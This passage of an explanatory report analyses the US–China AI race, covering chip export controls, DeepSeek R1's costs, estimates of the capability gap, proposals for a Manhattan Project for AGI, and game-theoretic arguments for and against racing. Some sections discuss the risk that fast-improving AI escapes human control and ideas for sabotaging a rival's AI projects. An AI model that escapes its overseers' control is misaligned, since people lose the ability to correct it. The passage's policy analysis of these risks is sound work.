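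The H200 has about the same processing power as the H800, which Washington had blocked in 2023, and its memory is faster. By 2026 Nvidia's best chips were from the newer Blackwell generation, so the United States was again letting China buy chips less advanced than the best American ones. This resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Yet the bureau justified the change by the need to maintain America's "technological superiority", the same aim that others had cited for withholding chips.

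### How many chips reached China

The Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links.

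Sales were probably much lower than approvals. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips. These sales show that Beijing limited imports but did not block them completely. Those limits are some of the best evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments but did not give a reason.

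Chips were also smuggled into China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total had reached the country. That is about a million chips if each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts. The estimate is uncertain because smuggling is secret, but it suggests that illegal supplies may have been as important as legal ones. Senators questioned Huang about smuggling on 3 December.

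### The rules in December 2026

Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. In May 2026 the US government reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign branches, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent computing time from, for example, a Malaysian company that owned the chips.

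A rule in force since 19 November restricts such arrangements. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals about 750 H200s. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 chips, each about as powerful as an H200.

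The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. It exempts qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to change course again. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains when it emerged in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

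### What DeepSeek R1 did

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, giving it mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct final answers. The model came to reason longer and more carefully because doing so earned more rewards.

R1 scored 79.8% on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek had matched a new kind of model about four months after OpenAI released the first preview of o1 in September 2024. It also let anyone download R1 and published a description of its method. However, R1 still trailed the best American model, o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released to customers.

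### What the $5.6 million paid for

Newspapers around the world reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3, the general model it used to make R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

This figure covered only the final training of V3. It left out earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries, data preparation and the price of the chips. DeepSeek noted in the paper that the figure excluded earlier research. At an assumed $30,000 each, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have cost about $60 million. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 more, with similar exclusions.

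The figure was therefore reasonable for the narrow set of costs it covered, but many people compared it with American companies' total spending on AI, which includes the costs DeepSeek had left out. V3 was still efficiently engineered, but a newcomer with $6 million could not have repeated it.

### What R1 showed about the controls

DeepSeek trained on Nvidia H800 chips, which it could buy legally until the rules changed in late 2023. A US House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips had also reached China through Singapore.

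According to Phenomenal World, supporters of the controls faced a dilemma because the controls were not stopping China whether or not DeepSeek had obtained banned chips. If it had, the ban had failed, and if it had not, it had shown that Chinese companies could innovate without American hardware.

A third possible explanation is that the 2022 rules restricted the wrong property of a chip. The H800 had nearly all the processing power of an H100, and DeepSeek wrote software to work around the slower connections between chips. R1 was a test of the 2022 rules rather than the stricter ones of 2023, because a laboratory can keep using chips for years after their sale is banned. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That is good evidence that the controls were hurting DeepSeek, even though they did not stop it from producing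 R1.

### The reaction

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for chips. They were wrong about the next two years, since Nvidia's shares reached a record high in October 2026. Cheaper AI can increase demand for chips if people use much more of it.

Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. Kai-Fu Lee had earlier compared AlphaGo's effect on China to Sputnik's effect on the United States.

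The Sputnik comparison exaggerated what had happened, because Sputnik was the first satellite and R1 was a cheaper version of something OpenAI had already sold. R1 did correct an American belief that Chinese companies were far behind, which gave American officials good reason to revise their estimate of China's ability. But they could learn little from R1 about the Chinese government's aims, since by Graylin's account the government had not known much about DeepSeek's progress either.

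### Four readings of the same chip

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe their study of how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1. They compared US government texts, Chinese state media, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each group tended to see the Nvidia chips behind R1 differently:

| | Officials or state media | Online public |
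|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | A reason to worry about Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | A sign that China still depended on Nvidia's software |

American officials saw a Chinese success with weakened chips as a reason to tighten controls. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, argued that R1 had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate. On Zhihu, engineers who were proud of DeepSeek pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The engineers were closer to the facts than Xinhua, because DeepSeek had used American chips and software.

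Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race helps create the evidence for one. Governments use the idea to justify restrictions and spending, which people then cite as proof of a race. The chip controls fit this pattern. Washington restricted chip exports, Nvidia made a weaker version, DeepSeek succeeded with it, and American officials cited that success to justify more restrictions. Officials likewise responded to R1's efficiency by calling for more energy and faster construction, when they could have concluded that the country needed fewer data centres.

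Liu and Widder go too far when they write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". A study of what people say can show that they fit the same event into different stories, but not whether any of those stories is true. R1's mathematics score, for example, did not depend on whether anyone mentioned Sputnik. Reddit and Zhihu users are also more interested in technology than most people, so the study is better evidence about enthusiasts than about public opinion.

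### How far behind are Chinese models?

Three organisations have measured the gap in different ways.

| Source | Date | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Spring 2026 | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% between the best American and best Chinese models |

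Epoch AI measured how long Chinese models took to match American scores on its Capabilities Index. At the recent rate of improvement of about 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about eight points.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields, including software engineering and cybersecurity, and compared its overall ability with that of earlier American models. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

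The AI Index, an annual review from Stanford University, used ratings from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. With ratings around 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the American model would win

1/(1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

of comparisons. The percentage itself means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing who wins.

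A model can be eight months behind and still win 44% of these comparisons because most people ask for things that both models do well, such as rewriting an email, and rarely notice the difference. The government's tests include long and difficult tasks, where a better model's advantage is more likely to show. The website is a better guide to competition for ordinary customers, while the government's tests are more relevant to hacking and automated research, the uses of AI that worry people most about a race.

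Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made. If a Chinese company releases a model that matches what an American one could do four months earlier, and no better Chinese model appears for the next six months, the gap grows to ten months. The next release may then suddenly shrink it. All three estimates predate Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Liu and Widder note that people in Washington and Silicon Valley greeted it by asking who was winning, as they had with R1.

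All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies have held back some of their strongest models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, while Chinese companies publish many of their best, so the true gap may be larger. Even a short gap would not show that China could take the lead, because following is easier than leading. A company that is behind already knows which methods work, and it can train its model on the leading model's answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing.

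### Shares of computing power

The gap in compute is much wider. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. Its database covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the shares are rough. The shares are also based on where the machines are rather than who uses them, so Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia have more compute than China's share suggests.

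A fivefold gap in compute is compatible with a lag of seven or eight months. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a fivefold reduction takes about 2.3 halvings, or 19 months, so a laboratory with a fifth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in that time even if it never bought another chip. Buying more chips, copying methods and concentrating its compute on one model would all shorten the lag.

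Compute also matters after training. A country with few chips may build one excellent model but be unable to run it for hundreds of millions of users, or to run thousands of copies to do research. If AI increasingly does AI research, China's shortage of chips will hold it back more than it did in 2025. Benchmark scores do not measure how many copies of a model a country can run, because a test needs only one. SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese laboratories to respond to the November rule by training models in China and running them abroad.

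### Does the lead leave room for caution?

Some supporters of the controls share Aschenbrenner's view that a lead allows more time for safety work. Dario Amodei supports the controls partly for this reason. An eight-month lead would easily have covered the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

However, Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI rather than DeepSeek, and OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week. A lead over China gives an American company little room for caution if another American company would overtake it in days. The companies could use the national lead for safety only if they slowed down together or the government made them slow down.

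Sullivan's speech was about technological leadership and military power, and the officials who wrote the controls did not say that they wanted time for safety. The controls could still leave time for caution as a side effect, but a government that wants the largest possible lead has no obvious point at which it would give up some of that lead to slow down.

### Did the controls push China to compete?

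Critics argue that the controls encouraged the Chinese innovation they were meant to prevent. An article in Phenomenal World says they were at least as likely to have spurred that innovation as to have contained it. When Nvidia can sell freely in China, a Chinese chipmaker with a worse product struggles to find customers. The ban protected such companies from that competition.

China wanted its own chips before the 2022 export controls. The State Council complained in 2017 that the country lacked high-end chips, and earlier US restrictions on companies such as Huawei had shown how easily Washington could cut off supplies. The 2022 controls probably made an existing effort more urgent. But the restrictions on chipmaking machines also hinder that effort, because Chinese chipmakers cannot quickly use customers' money to replace equipment that very few companies in the world can make.

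Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them would earn American companies money and give Chinese developers less reason to switch to Chinese chips. Huang, who was also defending Nvidia's revenue, defended sales in these terms, telling a podcaster that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). China hawks in Washington replied that every chip sold would help Chinese laboratories catch up.

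The strategy works only if China accepts being dependent. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark was badly received in China, where people remember the opium trade. Phenomenal World reports that Chinese officials quickly told developers not to buy the H20. Some of them probably already wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, and Lutnick's remark gave them a strong argument for doing so.

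The National Bureau of Asian Research's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* raises a related worry that the controls could weaken US leverage over China. A country that depends on its rival's chips has more to lose from a war, and a threat to cut off supplies loses its force once the supplies have stopped. The bureau's expert thinks careful controls could keep some of this leverage. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which China looks for other ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly around Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

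There is some evidence of such escalation. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American companies need for electronics and weapons. This was three months after the US had allowed H20 sales again, so relaxing one control had not calmed the dispute. The two governments were also fighting over tariffs and other restrictions, which makes it hard to attribute China's decision to the chip controls.

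In Armstrong's model of an AI race, the safety level a leader can maintain is its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Suppose export controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If they raise enmity to 0.9 instead, it falls to 0.33, and a disaster becomes more likely despite the longer lead. Researchers can estimate the lead in months, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much the controls have increased hostility.

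Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that some American experts think the controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance. Washington also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, on its list of restricted organisations. Sullivan is more hopeful. He said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that the Biden administration's approach had been to "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict, and that this could work even with very powerful AI. Events in November 2026 give him some support, because the rule on remote access took effect in the same week that Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, with AI still on the agenda.

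## The call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 an official US commission recommended that the government race to build AGI. The original Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, was driven by fear that Germany would build one first. Germany had largely given up on a bomb before the project was properly under way, but the Soviet Union later built one sooner than American intelligence expected. Both sides of the argument over AGI can therefore cite this history. The case for racing depends largely on whether AGI would give its first owner a dominance that the bomb did not.

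### The commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects American security. The first recommendation in its 2024 report was for Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, Congress would allow multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give AI projects a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

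One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was then an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, and later joined the Trump administration. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence behind Helberg's claim. The commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. Lovely found summaries of China's wish to lead in AI and to withstand American restrictions, but no evidence that it was racing to AGI.

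The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with each leading in some. This claim about ability does not show what China was trying to build. The commissioners may have relied on intelligence they could not publish, but then readers could not check it.

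Lovely also found basic mistakes. The commission referred to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and called OpenAI a model. More seriously, it defined AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could meet the first definition years before the second, so its director would not know when to declare success.

### What became of it

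Congress did not create the programme in the following year. In the defence act it passed in December 2025, it instead asked for a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project, at least in name. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the wartime project. He told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for research in fields such as biotechnology and fusion. The department signed up OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as partners. The order set no goal of building AGI. The programme applies AI to science, so it does little of what the commission had asked for.

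By then, private companies were already spending far more on AI than the US government had spent on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The four large American technology companies planned to spend roughly twenty times as much on AI in 2026 alone. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025.

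A state project would therefore add little money unless it were enormous. It might add security, since a government can protect secrets better than a company can, and it could order a pause that competing companies would not choose. These are better arguments for a state project than speed, which was the focus of the commission's wording.

The commission published its latest report on 18 November 2026. The report made 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security among the main themes, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

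### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the German army began a uranium programme the next year. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists, a head start and a government that would have used the weapon.

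| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1942 | The German army decides that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gives up control of the programme |
| June 1942 | The physicist Werner Heisenberg briefs Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who then supports only modest research |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project |
| November 1944 | An American intelligence team finds papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany has no bomb and is not close to one |
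| December 1944 | Joseph Rotblat leaves the project |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb |
| August 1945 | It drops two on Japan |

Germany had scaled back its atomic bomb program before the US Army took over the American one. The Americans learned this for certain more than two years later, though British intelligence suspected it by early 1944.

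Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he heard there was no German bomb, he asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Rotblat later recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He also recalled that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity, while others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan.

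The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and it continued after that fear had gone. By then it had a huge workforce, a nearly finished bomb and another enemy, Japan, to use it against. A crash programme to build AGI could acquire new purposes in the same way. If the United States discovered halfway through that China was not racing, the people running the programme would still have many reasons to continue.

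### The missile gap

In August 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 at the latest. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his successful presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was four, as Obsolete notes, while the United States had dozens.

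The 1958 estimate mainly described what Soviet factories could produce if the government ordered a large programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles, but he had decided to wait for a better design. Estimates of China's progress in AI carry the same risk, because a country's ability to race is easier to measure than whether it has decided to.

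The correction did not stop the American build-up either, and by 1967 the United States had deployed just over 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviet Union then built even more, and by 1972 it had about 1,600, counting those under construction. It would probably have expanded its force anyway, but after the early 1960s it was also catching up with a much larger American one. The Soviet lead that Kennedy had warned of emerged about a decade late, partly in response to the missiles the United States had built to close the supposed gap.

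### When the rival was real

Fear of a Soviet atomic bomb was justified. Stalin started a small programme during the war and greatly expanded it after Hiroshima. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given it the American design, which it copied closely.

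Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have gone ahead regardless.

Biological weapons are an even better example for people who distrust restraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

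American intelligence overestimated the German bomb program and Soviet missile force but underestimated the Soviet bomb program. These cases give no general rule for whether a feared rival is likely to be real.

The four years before the Soviet bomb, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, also give a rough test of how much power a lead provides. The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union in that time, and Stalin even blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949. The United States had few bombs, about 50 in mid-1948, and did not want another war. Those who believe a lead in AI would be decisive have to explain why it would be easier to turn into power.

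### Why second place might be intolerable

Aschenbrenner gave the fullest explanation in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. His argument begins with AI that can do the work of AI researchers. Companies could run millions of copies of it, so progress that would have taken a decade might take a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would speed up the rest of science, including weapons research.

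Automating AI research could make a small lead decisive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one country automates it eight months before its rival and then progresses ten times as fast. When the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made as much progress as would have taken 80 months, or nearly seven years, at the old speed. If the acceleration spreads to military technology, a lead that looked trivial on a benchmark would put the country a generation ahead in weapons.

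Aschenbrenner compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army within weeks and lost few soldiers. He thinks superintelligence could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding hidden submarines or making missile defences that work. He writes that countries with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

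The last step in the argument is that an authoritarian regime that won the race might never fall. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. AI could replace all of them and watch everyone else, so people might have no later chance to correct the mistake of letting the regime win.

This is a serious argument, and its first step looks stronger than it did in 2024 because AI already does a growing share of AI research. The argument doesn't depend on China racing today. If Chinese leaders would start racing once they understood what was at stake, waiting for proof that China is racing might leave America too little time to respond.

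### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it first brings a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is racing or will race. They question the second assumption in the most detail.

They suggest thinking of AI progress as a series of levels. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one with AI at level 15, but that doesn't mean it would dominate one at level 29. A country therefore needs a large lead, which is hard to keep because a follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the models themselves. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies reach level 2 or 3, while protection against the best-resourced state hackers requires level 5.

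In the eight-month example, theft would immediately erase the seven-year advantage if the thief had enough chips to run the model. This is partly why China's shortage of compute matters and why Aschenbrenner wanted much tighter security.

The leader also has to turn knowledge into power before the rival catches up. AI may design a superior drone in a day, but factories still have to make a hundred thousand of them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose comment Lovely added to his article, asks what the winner would do with a year of supremacy. It could attack its rival's AI projects, bribe the rival, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then face a competitor with AGI. The United States had no good answer to this question in 1945, when only it had the atomic bomb. Gwern thinks that anyone without an answer has no reason to race.

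Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a nuclear power could use countermeasures to defeat attempts to disarm it, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A country that fears for its submarines can build decoys, more launchers or better hiding places.

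Disarming a nuclear power also requires near-perfection. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one missile survives is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Even if each of 100 missiles had a 99.9% chance of being disabled, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one worked, and one missile can destroy a city. But this calculation assumes that the missiles fail independently. A superintelligent system might find a single flaw in the network that carries launch orders, which would make all 100 fail together.

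Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if it is assumed to be beyond what people can conceive. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They add that a state that merely feared losing its nuclear weapons might become dangerously quick to fire them in a crisis. Deterrence could therefore become less stable even if Fearon is right about the technology.

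By 2026, some specialists in US–China competition treated AGI as a serious possibility without assuming that whoever built it first would dominate. That August, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report argues that AGI would not automatically make its first owner dominant. It examines how each country could gain or lose power in different phases of AGI's emergence, and describes China's approach as mixed. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly considers it unlikely that either country will gain a lead large enough for hegemony. Its argument relies partly on researchers' growing doubts about rapid self-improvement, but those doubts are weaker support now that AI speeds up research at the leading laboratories.

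### What a rival might do first

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that a government that expected to be at its rival's mercy would then have a strong reason to attack before the rival finished building it.

They think an American project could avoid this danger in only three ways:

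- China does not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then China is not racing, and America has no reason to race either.
- America keeps its progress secret. That would be very difficult with such large data centres and so many staff.
- China thinks it can win. The race would then have to be close, leaving little time for safety.

America gains little by racing if China can steal its models, but if theft is impossible, attack becomes China's best remaining option. A Manhattan Project would gather the work in one heavily guarded place, which protects it against spies but gives an attacker a single target.

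Some advocates of an American lead have also given China reasons for alarm. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could easily read this as a plan to bring down the Chinese government.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack as a source of stability. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argued that neither side would make a bid for superintelligence if each knew that doing so would provoke sabotage, first by spies and hackers and only as a last resort by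 missiles.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they doubt it would last. Sabotage cannot stop better algorithms and chips from spreading, so a country might eventually no longer need the large data centres that its rival can attack. Better defences could also rule out hacking and leave missiles as the only threat. Deterrence works only if both sides know where the limit is, and two governments might disagree about whether a training run had gone too far, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also criticises the scheme, calling it a hyperactive version of mutual assured destruction with a constant danger of pre-emptive attack.

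Stokes considers sabotage from the point of view of a country that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him suggesting that hacking a rival's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and observing that ordinary bombs can destroy data centres. Wilkins reports that Stokes wants the United States to begin preparing for such action in case China leads. But the United States is currently ahead, so the same reasoning gives China more reason to prepare strikes on American data centres.

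Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless computing. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

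### Could the winner control what it built?

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI progress fast enough to give a country a decisive advantage is also the most likely to make people lose control of the AI. A country can get far ahead of its rivals only if its AI improves very quickly, which leaves little time to check that each new version is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

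Defenders of racing reply, as Anthropic's founders did, that safety researchers need powerful models to study. They add that better AI can do some of the research itself. These defenders may be right, but better AI speeds up safety research only if people use it for that, and people in a close race will want to use it to build the next model.

The scientists of the Manhattan Project faced a smaller version of this problem. Some worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take that risk. The scientists went ahead after calculating that it would not happen, but no one can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

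Katzke and Futerman also warn that winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the few people in charge of it could overpower the other branches of their own government. A secret emergency project would make this easier, because Congress and the courts would know less about it. The authoritarian danger, which is a reason not to let China win, therefore doesn't automatically justify a Manhattan Project.

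Racing can still be rational for a sufficiently frightened government. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which would be just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. If an agreement could reduce the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back. The decision depends on how much American restraint would change China's behaviour.

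### Which assumptions matter most

The two papers put this disagreement into tables of payoffs like the one in the first section. Here are their numbers for one country, with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's taken after they have allowed for the dangers of racing and the doubts about a decisive advantage:

| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
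| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so even a little trust is enough. They call this a trust dilemma. Their conclusion depends heavily on rating mutual restraint five times as good as winning alone (10 versus 2). Somebody who expects America to win safely and use its power well would reject that ratio.

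Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers support restraint less than their conclusion implies. If its rival holds back, a country earns 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the country earns 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. Their case for restraint depends on a further claim, that a country's own choice influences its rival's. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China holds back if America does, but only a 30% chance if America races. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to America, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. If the chance were 80% whatever America did, racing would be worth 2.6 and America should race.

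Evidence about China's aims therefore bears on whether China is racing now, which the public evidence makes doubtful, and on whether an American crash programme would make it start. Rendall and colleagues think such a programme might. They also note that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race to superintelligence, since it has agreed to sell China advanced chips. Sakharov's account of Stalin is a warning that some rivals will not respond to restraint, although Xi's government has so far been willing to slow its own companies for other reasons.

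The other crucial number in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table is the 0 for coming second. Raising it above 1 would make holding back the better choice for any *p* below 1, even if America had no influence on China. The case for racing therefore depends on whether coming second is worse than a race between two frightened nuclear powers, each short of time to make its AI safe. It could be worse if a lead of a few months brings permanent domination, but it probably isn't if the country in second place keeps its nuclear deterrent and catches up within a year or two.

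A government can also try to make second place safer, which would give it less reason to gamble on reaching AGI first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is itself a serious danger to American security. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would gain less from attacking it and have less reason to try. Their model is the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable by building forces that could survive a first strike.

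## The AI Action Plan and the use of the race against regulation

Congress never funded a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the idea of a race with China was already part of US national strategy. In 2021 an official commission led by a former Google chief executive used the idea to argue for more public spending and tighter export controls. Since 2025 the Trump administration and several large technology companies have used it mainly to argue for fewer rules. They have not always succeeded. Lobbyists presented a ban on state AI laws as a way to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it.

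### The National Security Commission on AI

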